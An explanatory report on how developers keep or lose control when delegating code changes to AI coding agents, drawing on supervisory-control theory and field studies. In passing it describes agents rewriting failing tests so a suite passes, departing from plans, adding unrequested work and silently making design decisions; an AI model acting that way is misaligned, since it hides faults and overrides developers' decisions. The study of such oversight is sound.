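# Delegating code changes to AI coding agents: when developers keep control and when they lose it

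## What coding agents do and what developer control means

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task in many steps, reading files, editing them and running commands on its own. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. A developer describes a bug or a new feature in ordinary language, and the agent returns changed code. The developer may know exactly what changed, or only that the software still runs. How much control the developer keeps depends on which parts of the work they handed over. These parts are easiest to see in how programmers changed software before agents existed.

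### From an edit to a release

All but the smallest programs consist of many text files, which together are called the codebase. Programmers group these files into modules. Each module does one job and has a fixed set of operations that the rest of the program can use, called its public interface. An email module might have a single public operation, "send this text to this address", and keep the rest of its code hidden from other modules. Code that calls an operation in another module depends on that module, so changing the module can break the calling code.

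Teams keep their code in a shared repository that records every past version, and developers do not normally edit the shared code directly. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes how a developer makes a branch (a separate line of work), saves changes to it, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the shared code. The pull request shows the diff, a line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes, and colleagues comment on particular lines while automated checks run. Once the reviewers approve and the required checks pass, the developer merges the branch, and the change reaches users with the next release.

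The main automated check is the test suite. *Testing Overview*, Bender's chapter on testing practice at Google, gives the example of a calculator test that subtracts 5 from 2 and fails unless the result is −3. A suite consists of hundreds or thousands of such tests, which a computer can run after every edit. It protects only the behaviour that someone has written a test for. Teams often measure coverage, the share of lines that run during the tests, but Bender points out that coverage shows only that a line ran, not what happened as a result.

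At Google, a colleague reviews nearly every code change to confirm that it is correct and that another engineer can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase must also approve the change, and considers whether the team has the expertise to maintain it. Google values the check on comprehension more than the check on correctness. Reviewers ask the author why the change takes the form it does, and both learn from the answer. All of this depends on the author knowing the code, but when an agent wrote it, the developer who asked for the change may be the first person to read it.

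### The working loop of an agent

AI came into programming as autocomplete in 2021, according to *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025). An autocomplete tool suggests the next piece of code while the developer types, and the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. An agent, by contrast, works from an editor or a terminal and changes the code itself, across as many files as the task requires.

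*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how a coding agent handles a request. The program that surrounds the language model first assembles a prompt from the developer's request, the project's standing instructions, a list of available tools, and a description of the working folder and the agent's permissions there. The model then either writes a final message or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the surrounding program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again with the longer text. This repeats until the model writes a message without a tool call, and control returns to the user. A single turn, from request to final message, can contain hundreds of tool calls.

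On an ordinary task, the agent's loop is to read, plan, edit, run the tests, correct and report. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the suite to find which tests fail, reads the error output, then finds and reads the relevant files. It may also write down a plan, for which Codex has a built-in tool. Then it edits the files and runs the tests again. If some still fail, the new errors go into the prompt and the agent tries another edit. If all pass, it reports what it did.

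The model also determines when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a turn started by a user's prompt ends when the model judges that it has finished or needs more context. The developer may therefore receive code that doesn't work, even though the agent judged that it did.

A model can take in only a limited length of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the surrounding program replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that this can lose detailed instructions from early in the session, so a developer who types "leave the database code alone" at the start cannot count on the agent still having that instruction hours later. Lasting rules belong in an instruction file, a text file in the codebase such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at the start of each session.

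A developer can watch and interrupt an interactive agent as it works. In Claude Code, the developer can stop the agent at once with one key, or type a correction that the model receives before its next step. How often the agent asks for permission depends on its mode. In plan mode, it explores and proposes changes without editing source files. In manual mode, it asks before editing files or running shell commands. A looser mode lets it edit files without asking, but it still asks before most other commands. In auto mode, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo the edit, but it saves no such copy of a remote database that the agent alters.

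An autonomous agent receives a task, works alone and returns a finished change, often as a pull request. An interactive agent can run the same internal loop while its user watches. If the user stops watching, the agent is autonomous until they return. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) divides the supervision of an agent into stages, and it separates watching the agent run (Monitor) from turning to something else (Wait). A developer can alternate between the two within a single run.

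### Refactoring and architectural decisions

Refactoring is a particularly hard task for developers to keep control of. *Definition Of Refactoring* (Fowler, 2004) defines it as changing the internal structure of software to make it easier to understand and modify without changing its observable behaviour. Refactoring proceeds in small steps, such as renaming an operation, moving it to another file or redirecting the code that calls it. Fowler says each step leaves the system fully working. The benefit comes later, when the next feature takes less work to add.

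An architectural decision is a choice about how a system is divided and how its parts depend on each other, and it is hard to reverse. *The Software Architect's Role in the Digital Age* (Hohpe, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2016) describes "decisions that are costly to change" as the traditional business of software architects. Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) says such decisions affect structure, dependencies, interfaces, construction techniques, and non-functional qualities of the whole system (speed, for example). Fowler's *Software Architecture Guide* adds programmer Ralph Johnson's view that architecture is the shared understanding expert developers have of a system's design. If that is right, an architecture exists partly in people's heads, and a team can lose some of it even if no file changes.

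Refactoring across many files involves deciding where the code goes, which operations the new module offers and which parts of the program may depend on it. These are architectural decisions, whether or not anybody notices making them. The test suite is little help in judging them. Google advises writing tests that call the code's public interface and ignore how it works inside, so that developers can rearrange the inside without rewriting the tests. A program in which every module depends on every other therefore passes the same tests as a cleanly divided one, provided the outputs match.

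Passing tests also don't establish that behaviour stayed the same, because a suite only samples it. Brittle tests check the internals of the code, so they fail after harmless changes such as a new name. An agent can make a failing test pass by changing either the code or the test. Ideally, a refactoring requires no changes to existing tests, as Bender notes, so edited tests in a refactoring diff deserve a close look. Some edits will be legitimate repairs of brittle tests, but others may have removed the only check on a behaviour that the refactoring broke.

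### Guiding, delegating and the four parts of control

A developer can guide an agent through a task, such as a refactoring, or delegate the task to it. When guiding, the developer makes the design decisions, gives the agent small steps and checks each one. When delegating, the developer states a goal, lets the agent decide how to reach it and judges the result. Much work falls between these two extremes. For example, a developer who writes a detailed plan and then leaves the agent alone for an hour has guided the design and delegated the execution.

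Anthropic's advice to users of Claude Code is "delegate, don't dictate", meaning that they should give the agent context and direction, as they would a capable colleague, and let it work out which files to read and which commands to run. Developers who delegate in this way still judge the result. "Vibing", as programmers call it, goes further. Huang and colleagues describe it as trusting the AI instead of carefully reviewing the code.

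The scale from guiding to delegating is separate from the distinction between interactive and autonomous agents. A developer who watches an interactive agent work but approves whatever it proposes is delegating. A developer can also guide an autonomous agent by giving it a series of small, exactly specified tasks and reading each diff.

Developer control consists of four things: deciding the design, checking the change, understanding the code, and being able to take over. In the stages that Park and colleagues distinguish, the developer decides the design mostly in Plan, by setting the goals, limits and approach. The written plan is also the agent's first instruction. The developer checks the change in Monitor and again in Review, once the work is complete. A developer who finds a fault in review can prompt the agent again (Teach) or correct the code by hand (Manual Fix), but Manual Fix requires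 being able to take over. Understanding has no stage of its own and develops, if at all, during the others.

A developer can have some of the four without the others. A developer who runs the tests and tries out the new feature has checked the change to some extent without understanding it. One who reads a colleague's code carefully may understand a design that somebody else decided. A developer can also follow an explanation of code and still be unable to repair it.

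Understanding code also includes knowing the reasons for its design. Cognitect describes a newcomer who finds a past decision without its rationale and can only accept it blindly or change it blindly. A team that accepts too many decisions blindly becomes afraid to change anything, while a blind change may damage something the decision protected. Cognitect proposes keeping a one- or two-page record of each significant decision in the repository, with its context and consequences. If an agent makes the decision and leaves no such record, developers can end up as newcomers to their own codebase. Some writers include the resulting lack of understanding in what they call cognitive debt.

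### An invented example: payment logic in forty files

Suppose an online shop has payment code in forty files. Each file works out the amount due, adds tax and has an outside company charge the customer's card. A developer wants to move this code into one payment module that all forty files would call.

The developer does not know that three of the files, which serve wholesale customers, round differently. The other thirty-seven compute the tax on the whole order and round once, while these three round the tax on each item. For an order of three items at €0.35 each, with tax at 10% and half cents rounded up, the tax on the €1.05 total is €0.105, which rounds to €0.11. The tax on each item is €0.035, which rounds to €0.04, for a total of €0.12. The tax tests all use an order for a single item at €10.00, where both methods give €1.00.

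Suppose first that the developer guides the agent. She starts in plan mode and asks it to list every place in the code that charges a card. She then decides that the new module will offer two operations, charge and refund, and must not depend on the code for orders or customers, so that the team can test it on its own. She records these decisions and her reasons on one page. The agent writes the module and converts a single file. She reads the diff, runs the tests and saves the change, and the remaining files follow in batches of three.

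In the sixth batch, the diff deletes a loop that rounds tax item by item. The developer stops the agent and asks a colleague in accounting, who knows that the wholesale contracts require this rounding. The module gets an option for it, and the test suite gets a test with three items at €0.35.

Here the developer decided the design before any code moved, and she checked the change fourteen times, once for the first file and once for each of thirteen batches. She understood the change because she read it. She could have taken over after any batch, because each one left the shop working and she knew which files remained. But small steps don't guarantee any of this. If she had started approving batches without reading them after the fourth, she would still have decided the design, but the wholesale rounding would have been lost.

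Now suppose she delegates. She writes "Move all payment logic into one module; all tests must pass" and turns to other work. The agent finds the forty files, chooses an interface, writes the module and updates the files to call it. Two old tests fail because they call a function that no longer exists. The agent rewrites them, and the suite passes. It then opens a pull request with a clear summary and forty-three changed files (the forty callers, the module and two test files).

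The developer sent a request that didn't specify a design, which left the design to the agent, and the agent decided it when it chose the module's interface. All forty files now round once, but in this version the module also looks up each customer in the customer database itself. That saves every caller a line of code and ties payments to customer records from then on. This is an architectural decision, and the developer doesn't yet know about it.

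She can still check the change. Google's *Navigating a CL in review* ("CL" is Google's term for a change under review) advises reviewers to ask first whether the change makes sense, then to read its main part, and to send any serious design objection before reading the rest. If she opens the new module first, she will probably notice the tie to the customer database and can have it removed. She then makes some of the decisions herself, but part of the work has to be redone. The rounding is harder to catch because it involves three odd deletions among forty similar ones, and she may well ask the agent to split the change into smaller ones. If she instead merges after reading the summary and seeing that the tests pass, she has given up checking too, and some weeks later a wholesale customer reports an invoice that is one cent short.

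At that point she can see the state of the other two parts. She knows that a payment module exists but has never read it. She can read it now or have the agent explain it, which may take an afternoon for one module. She will see from the code that it rounds once per order, but not why, because no person chose that, and the old files that could have given her a clue survive only in the repository's history. Whether she can take over depends on her experience. If she wrote payment code for years, she can probably find and fix the fault alone, whereas a colleague who has only delegated such work may have to ask the agent that introduced it.

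She could also have written a fuller brief, in which she specified the two operations, banned any dependence on orders or customers, told the agent to leave existing tests alone unless she agreed, and asked it to report every difference between the forty files before moving any of them. She would then have made most of the decisions and had a fair chance of learning about the rounding in time, and the agent would still have done the moving by itself. She would have had to read the report, and the new module as well if she wanted to understand it.

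## What theory predicts about delegating code

By the mid-1980s, researchers had described in some detail what happens to pilots and plant operators who hand work to machines but remain in charge. Around the same time, a computer scientist argued that the text of a program is the less important part of it. These arguments lead to fairly specific predictions about developers who delegate code changes to agents.

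### Supervising a machine and taking over from it

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, studied supervisory control, in which a person directs a computer that operates a machine such as an aircraft. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) lists five things the supervisor does. She plans, then teaches the computer by giving it commands. She monitors the execution to discover when it fails or finishes, and intervenes by taking manual control or reprogramming the computer. She also learns from the experience. Park and colleagues, who based their seven stages for coding agents on these five, describe the five as a cycle in which an intervention can lead straight back to new instructions and the supervisor uses what she learns in the next plan.

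On this account, a developer can hand over the execution and stay in control. She loses control at whichever stage she skips, and she has to work out later whatever she leaves out of the plan. The one-line request about the payment module, for example, left her to do nearly all the planning during review.

Coding agents also give the supervisor less control than Sheridan's machines did. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), an essay from the 1980s, describes a supervisor who gives a robot goals and limits, typically as if-then rules, for the robot to execute. A coding agent gets a few paragraphs of English. One developer told Park and colleagues that a plan cannot capture all of a developer's intent, and that the agent guesses some of it. Sheridan partly expected this loss of control. He thought that supervisors would keep only planning, setting goals and teaching, that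 AI researchers were already encroaching on the planning, and that the last human task might be deciding what is good.

Monitoring depends on what the supervisor believes about the system, and Sheridan distinguishes how definite a belief is from whether it is true. He calls the first knowledge and measures it as a reduction in entropy (uncertainty, counted in bits). Someone who faces four equally likely possibilities and becomes certain of one gains log₂ 4 = 2 bits, even if she has picked the wrong one. He calls the match between belief and world calibration. He adds that no evidence can change the mind of someone who gives a possibility zero probability and updates by Bayes' rule. The payment developer never considered that the forty files might round differently, which is close to giving that possibility zero probability, so three odd deletions in a diff were unlikely to alarm her. A confident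 summary from the agent makes her more certain about the change, but not necessarily better calibrated.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considers industrial plants where an automatic system runs the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator brings the process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill decays without use, so an expert who has only monitored for a long time may have become a novice again. But taking over requires more skill than usual, because the process is already behaving abnormally. Operators' knowledge of the process also fades, and people acquire such knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations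 could not be expected to have.

The monitoring left to the operator is also hard. Even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approving an agent's permission requests one after another is probably a similar task. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A coding agent hides a fault when it rewrites a failing test to make it pass.

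For code, this suggests that developers who learned to program by hand will supervise agents well at first and less well as their practice lapses, while those who start out with agents may never acquire the skill. Better agents worsen the problem in one respect, because developers take over less often. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested that operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or else practise on a simulator.

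Only some of this carries over to software. A plant operator may have seconds or minutes, whereas a developer can usually leave a branch unmerged overnight and think about it, and Bainbridge granted that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure. The loss of knowledge does carry over, as does the time needed to understand the system's current state. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the process, but a developer who has to repair a failing payment system at night, in code she has never read, does not have that time.

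### What the program text leaves out

To understand why three files rounded differently, the payment developer needed knowledge of that particular program as well as general skill. Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that such knowledge is the main product of programming, and that code and documentation are secondary. He called it a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense that a person who has a theory of an activity can do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program can say which part of the real world each piece of code handles and why the code is as it is. She can also see how a requested change resembles what the program already does. Naur thought that such resemblances, like the likeness between two faces, cannot be reduced to rules, and so no document can hold the whole theory.

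His main example is a good compiler written by group A, which group B wanted to extend to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group A gave group B the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. Members of group A saw the mistakes at once and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

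A change can usually be made in several ways that all behave correctly, but only someone who has the theory of the program can tell which of them fit it. A developer who lets an agent design one change after another can be expected to lose this ability first and later find that the program's structure has decayed. Naur says a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it still produces useful results, and that this becomes apparent when nobody can respond intelligently to a request for a change. By this definition, a program that agents wrote and no person ever studied would never have been alive, because nobody ever held its theory.

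Naur's evidence is thin, because besides the compiler he offers only one other case. In that case, the long-standing maintainers of a monitoring system of about 200,000 lines easily cleared up problems that customers' programmers could not solve even with the documentation. Both cases support the claim that documents were not enough for those readers. His stronger claim, that nobody can rebuild a theory from documents alone, follows mostly from his premise that a theory cannot be written down. He also softens that claim by calling revival costly and likely to produce a somewhat different theory. The agent itself might hold the theory. Ryle's test concerns only what someone can do, so an agent that explains a program, justifies it and extends it sensibly might pass, although Naur ties theories to human beings. But the developer would still lack the theory and would have to rely on the agent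 to judge whether its own changes were good.

Psychologists study a more general version of this trade-off, which they call cognitive offloading. It means using a physical action to make a task less mentally demanding, such as entering an appointment in a calendar instead of remembering it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reviews three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues with 172 participants each. Offloading improved performance on the immediate task but worsened it on an unexpected memory test. The harm almost vanished when participants had to offload but knew the test was coming. A developer who knows she will have to explain a module may therefore learn more from the same diff than one who never expects to see it again. These experiments tested memory rather than programming, but controlled experiments with programmers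 have since measured losses of comprehension as well.

Losing understanding in this way adds to cognitive debt. The debt metaphor comes from Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared shipping immature code to borrowing, because it saves time now but slows development later. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses cognitive debt to mean the erosion of a team's shared understanding of a system. Oertel and colleagues define it for an individual, as understanding a system too little for a specific task. By that definition, the payment developer has no debt if she only needs to reword a receipt, but a lot if she needs to change how the shop computes tax. A team may also have no trouble with a task because one member understands the code, then fall into debt when that person leaves.

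Some researchers also use the term for a decline in ability, but a developer can be in debt without having lost any skill, as when an expert in her first week at a new company barely understands its code. Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Agents That Teach*, which proposes a tool that teaches developers while an agent works. Knowledge debt, in their terms, grows when an agent makes changes that the developer doesn't fully understand, while skills atrophy when she stops practising them. Because debt is specific to one codebase, she can clear it by studying the code or leave it behind by changing jobs, whereas she will still lack a lost skill in her next job until she practises again. The two interact, since a developer who has become poor at reading code needs longer to clear any debt.

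### A break-even rule

Oertel and colleagues point out that time saved in generating code may only be deferred until someone has to correct, extend or verify it. A simple rule helps to see when this happens. Delegating a task saves time if

s + r + p·c < m

where s is the time the developer spends specifying the task, r the time she spends reviewing the result, p the chance that the result fails, c the time a correction then takes, and m the time she would need to do the whole task by hand. The agent's own running time counts only if she sits and waits for it.

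Suppose a developer needs 15 minutes to specify a task, 30 to review the agent's work and 60 to correct it when the agent fails, which happens three times in ten. The expected time is 15 + 30 + 0.3 × 60 = 63 minutes. Delegation then saves 57 minutes on a task that takes 120 minutes by hand, but loses 23 on one that takes 40.

Delegating loses time on the 40-minute task and saves time on the 120-minute task, however reliable the agent is. It would take 45 minutes if the agent never failed and 105 if it always failed. The failure rate matters only for tasks that take between 45 and 105 minutes by hand. For a 60-minute task, for example, delegation saves time if the agent fails less than a quarter of the time. For short tasks, a better agent helps only if it also needs a shorter brief or less review, as in weak-link models of production, where the slowest step limits the whole process. Bainbridge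 cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. A reviewer who works out the whole solution to judge the agent's version duplicates work in the same way.

Skipping the review can increase the expected total time. The developer spends 15 minutes and merges the change, but the agent still fails three times in ten, and the faults now surface after release. If a late correction takes 240 minutes, because she has to trace a customer's complaint through code she is reading for the first time, the expected total is 15 + 0.3 × 240 = 87 minutes, or 24 more than with the review. If the next change to this code also requires the 30 minutes of reading that she skipped, the total reaches 117 minutes, only 3 less than doing the task by hand. Even without that later reading, skipping the review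 saves time in this example only if a late correction takes less than 160 minutes. That may well be true of a script she will run once and delete, but it is unlikely for payment code.

The rule optimistically assumes that review catches every fault, and it counts only time. It leaves out the practice the developer would have gained by doing the task by hand, and the part of the program's theory she would have learned. If she delegates every task for which the rule favours delegation, she may save time on each but end up unable to do any of them alone. Her reviews and corrections will then take longer, but so will work by hand. If m, the time the task takes by hand, grows fastest, the rule will favour delegation more as her ability declines.

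### The comparison with compilers

The main reply to these worries is that programmers stopped reading compiler output decades ago without harm, so perhaps they can stop checking source code too.

Programmers could stop inspecting every machine instruction because other people had found different ways to check. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) traces this history from FORTRAN, which in 1957 replaced much handwritten machine code with automatic translation. As inspecting every instruction became impractical, computer scientists turned to proofs that a compiler is correct (1967) and standard test suites (1973). Later they added checks on individual translations, compilers with formal proofs of correctness, and tests that feed random programs to several compilers and compare the results. Much of this work covers the compiler itself, so users don't have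 to repeat it for each program.

That is possible because the definition of a programming language determines what a program means, so a compiler's output can be judged right or wrong without knowing what the programmer intended. Ferris and Bonilla note that agents infer intent the user has not stated, and may modify their own tests. The request "Move all payment logic into one module" could produce a module that rounds once per order or one that rounds per item. No proof about the agent could show that it chose correctly, because the request doesn't specify which is correct. Compilers also left design to programmers, who still wrote the source code and so kept the theory of the program, whereas a developer who delegates to an agent may have written only the request.

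The comparison with compilers works better for skill. Few programmers today could write their program in machine code, but this does them little harm because they hardly ever have to take over from a compiler. If agents became as dependable as compilers at carrying out complete specifications, Bainbridge's problem would shrink too. Incomplete specifications would remain a problem, since even a very capable agent has to guess or ask, though it may guess better.

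Refactoring is closer to compiling than most programming is, because the behaviour must stay the same and the old code supplies much of the specification that the request leaves out. The shop could run the old and new payment code on a year of past orders and compare the amounts. Some wholesale invoices would differ by a cent, so the team would learn about the change in rounding without reading the diff. But the comparison would not reveal that the module now depends on the customer database.

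## Field observations and interviews on keeping design decisions

To keep the payment module independent of the customer database, the developer had to rule out that dependence beforehand or notice it in the code. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), which proposes a way of programming around explicit design decisions, warns that agents silently fill in details a developer leaves open. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026), a study of how prompts affect software structure, cites earlier work in which different wordings of the same task produced differently structured systems. Developers may therefore influence a system's structure through their wording without intending to.

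Experienced developers know this, and many try to settle the design before the agent starts. Four research groups have described how they do it.

### Who the researchers studied

Huang and colleagues watched 13 developers between August and October 2025, each working for 45 minutes on a task of their own choice, and interviewed them afterwards. All had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers also emailed a survey to 4,141 GitHub users who had been active in AI-related projects, and analysed 99 responses. They wanted enthusiasts, who would have worked out ways of using agents, so the survey can't show how common these practices are among developers in general.

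*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 regular agent users in July and August 2025. Twelve of the users and all three researchers worked at Microsoft.

Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes, then asked them to draw how they supervise the agents. The researchers had explained Sheridan's stages first, which may have made the drawings resemble those stages more closely. They also analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, with 12,912 comments. They picked the threads in which a language model had found the most remarks on supervision, so developers who supervise closely are probably overrepresented.

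In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers of software engineering (SE) agents between February and May 2026 and surveyed another 80. Of the 20 interviewees, 18 also use such agents in their daily work.

People who know a researcher is watching probably review more carefully than usual, and interviews capture only what people remember and are willing to report. A 45-minute session is too short to show whether a design holds up when the next feature is added. None of the four studies measured whether developers who plan more end up with better software. The two earliest studies describe developers working with 2025 models. Huang and colleagues expect that better tools may reduce the need to read every line, but not the need for supervision.

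### Approving a written plan

Huang and colleagues watched 13 developers. Eleven of them worked on something new rather than only debugging, and all eleven controlled the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. None of the survey questions were about control, but 50 of the 99 respondents mentioned that they decided on the architecture themselves.

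Huang and colleagues also counted how many respondents called agents suitable or unsuitable for various tasks. Respondents named the tasks themselves, so most counts are small.

| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Simple refactoring and cleanup | 14 | 0 |
| General refactoring | 18 | 3 |
| Complex refactoring or improving architecture | 1 | 4 |
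| High-level planning, such as architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Business logic or tasks that need domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Integrating with existing or legacy code | 3 | 17 |

These respondents would let an agent carry out a plan but were divided about letting it make one. Some who planned with agents used them to brainstorm or criticise a proposal. Twelve respondents said agents could not replace human expertise or decision making, and nobody said they could. The payment refactoring includes both work they would delegate and work they were more reluctant to hand over, because redirecting forty files to a new module is repetitive, while choosing the module's boundaries is architecture and the tax rules are business logic.

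Large refactorings can still go well. One of the observed developers had moved a project to React, a library for building user interfaces, in three days instead of an estimated two weeks, and had found no bugs since. Huang and colleagues suspect this worked because React is so common and the old code served as a scaffold.

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe developers who watch agents at work and review the finished code, but also two forms of oversight that take place before the agent writes any code. They call these a priori control and co-planning. In a priori control, the developer sets limits that apply to every task, such as banned libraries or files the agent may never delete. In co-planning, the developer and agent work out the approach to a particular task.

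Co-planning often means questioning the agent's proposal. One developer asks it why two classes (units of code that bundle data with operations on that data) are necessary and why it lays out the folders as it does. By asking, the developer keeps control of how the system is divided. Another interviewee explained how a vague plan can lead to a poor interface. If a developer describes a journey from X to Y with a break at T, the agent may write code that always stops at T, when the code should have a parameter for how long to stop. The payment developer would face the same problem if she wrote in her plan only that rounding differs for wholesale customers. The agent might list those customers inside the module, whereas she would want an option that any caller could set.

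Some developers avoid this problem by writing the central piece of code themselves. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees does this when the agent's plan keeps missing the point, and leaves the rest to the agent. A Reddit user in Park and colleagues' sample gives the agent pseudocode (an outline of the program in informal notation) to fill in, partly to be sure they know the codebase's design. This way, the developer keeps control of the algorithm and the interface and retains some understanding of the code.

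Plans also state what the agent must leave alone. Reddit users described lists of non-goals, such as "do not rewrite y", and a "change contract" that names the files the agent may edit, the expected behaviour and the parts it must not touch. This lets the developer control the scope of the change, but not necessarily its dependencies. If the payment developer had put the customer code off limits, the agent could not have edited it, but the new module could still have called it unless she had added a separate line banning that.

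Even a careful plan omits what the developer doesn't know. Some Reddit users have the agent interview them until it has no questions left, and others have a second model criticise the first one's plan. Neither method would have explained the wholesale rounding, because the reason for it was in a contract and known to a colleague in accounting. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees similarly said that some knowledge passes only by word of mouth, so a developer asks a colleague why the code is as it is, but "the model has no way to ask". Some teams therefore set up their agents to pause instead of guessing when such knowledge is missing, and a developer then finds the person who has it. About 84% of Lyu and colleagues' survey respondents rated this practice effective.

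Agents can also depart from a plan. Reddit users reported agents that changed the criteria as they went or added work nobody had requested. Yet several of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees treated the plan as a record of what the agent did and checked it instead of the code. If the payment plan says the module must not use the customer database, that shows only what the developer decided, so she still has to check the module's imports, the lines that name the other code it uses.

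Approving a plan also doesn't help much if the developer cannot judge it. Ferris and Bonilla describe a healthcare platform whose operator had no formal training in software engineering. She approved or revised each proposed approach before the agent implemented it, and she decided what went into production, but she did not review the code. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies for independent recommendations. Although she made the decisions, much of the technical judgement behind them came from the models.

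### Taking small steps

Two of the developers Huang and colleagues observed had worked out plans of 70 and 71 steps with an agent, but neither had the agent execute more than six steps at once. The median across participants was 1.8 steps per prompt. A third developer wrote out the steps for a new feature and ended the prompt by telling the agent to do only the first.

This is partly because agents can be inconsistent. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees had learned not to leave an agent alone on a whole project, because it would make an important technical decision in one part, forget it, and hours later decide differently in another, producing "a hodgepodge of a project". A small task, such as writing a single function with specified inputs and outputs, leaves the agent little to decide. Working in small steps lets the developer define the interfaces between the parts and gives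 her a chance to notice when two parts follow different designs. In the payment example, she could compare the first converted file with her plan before the agent copied its pattern to the other thirty-nine.

Each step also takes time. In the break-even rule, it adds some specification and some review. Two of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees said they had to review the code again after every correction, because the agent might have changed something else. Another did not know in advance when guiding the agent would take more effort than the agent saved.

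Small tasks may also explain why these interviewees rarely watched their agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest the agents finished so quickly that a glance or a final review seemed enough. Those who did step in found it hard to get an agent back on track. One interviewee usually stopped the agent, rewrote the prompt and started again.

The right amount of work to give an agent at once depends on the model. A respondent to Huang and colleagues' survey noticed in 2025 that newer models could handle larger tasks. By the summer of 2026, some Reddit users reported that with a thorough plan they could let agents run for days. Others still broke features into smaller pieces than they would when programming by hand, and said this improved the results. One recommended writing down in advance what counts as finished, for example that a particular test passes and nothing outside a particular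 file has changed.

How a developer can correct a design fault depends on when she discovers it. In Park and colleagues' framework, she revises the plan as often as necessary before the agent starts, which takes little more than rewriting some text. If she notices a fundamental problem while watching the agent, she stops it and returns to planning. If she finds a fault only in review, she has to correct a finished structure and review it again after each fix. One Reddit user described how, over a series of such fixes, an agent starts to build on its own earlier assumptions. In the payment module, for example, a second prompt could move the customer lookup to another file but leave the dependence in place.

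In the optional seventh stage, Update Assets, developers record lessons from one task for use in later ones. A developer who had removed the customer lookup could add a rule against it to the project's instruction file.

### Writing rules in instruction files

One interviewee in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study called the instruction file "the most important asset" and constantly revised it, while another used the agent's default settings. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of such files, found a median length of 818 words per project. About half the projects told agents to verify their work before declaring it done.

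An instruction file can specify which parts of a program may depend on which others, and where new code belongs. The file for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, describes the editor's layers and folders. *ContextCov* (2026), which presents a tool for enforcing such rules, gives the hypothetical example of an agent adding a small function for tidying file paths. The agent might put the function next to the first code that calls it, which would complete the task but break the layering. If the agent follows a written rule about where such code belongs, the people who designed the layers keep control of that choice.

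In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) tested whether such rules match the code. They searched 3,602 instruction files from open-source projects and found 184 dependency rules that a program could check. Existing code already violated 33 of these rules (18%) when they were written. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. One project banned a library from its business code, which already imported it in 107 places.

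Such a rule describes the architecture the team wants, but the agent also reads the code, which contains 107 examples of the opposite. A new developer would probably ask a colleague whether the team was in the middle of a change. Ghimire and Damian recommend that the file state the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. The payment developer could write that no code outside the new module may charge a card, and list the files that still do.

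Of 7,480 later commits (saved sets of changes) that touched code covered by a rule, only 14 introduced a new violation. The rate was 0.29% for commits with traces of an agent (five commits) and 0.16% for the others (nine commits), but with so few violations, the difference could be due to chance. The low rates are also not strong evidence that the rules were being deliberately followed, since many of these commits may have made changes that were unlikely to break a rule anyway.

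Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, tested compliance with a wider range of instructions by checking agents' commits with automatically generated scripts. Across 2,053 instructions, agents complied on average in 59.8% of the commits to which an instruction applied, but the median was 100%. At least half of the instructions were followed in every commit to which they applied, while many others were never followed. This split may be partly due to instructions that applied to a single commit, which could only score 0% or 100%. In a manual check, only 71% of the scripts measured what the instruction required.

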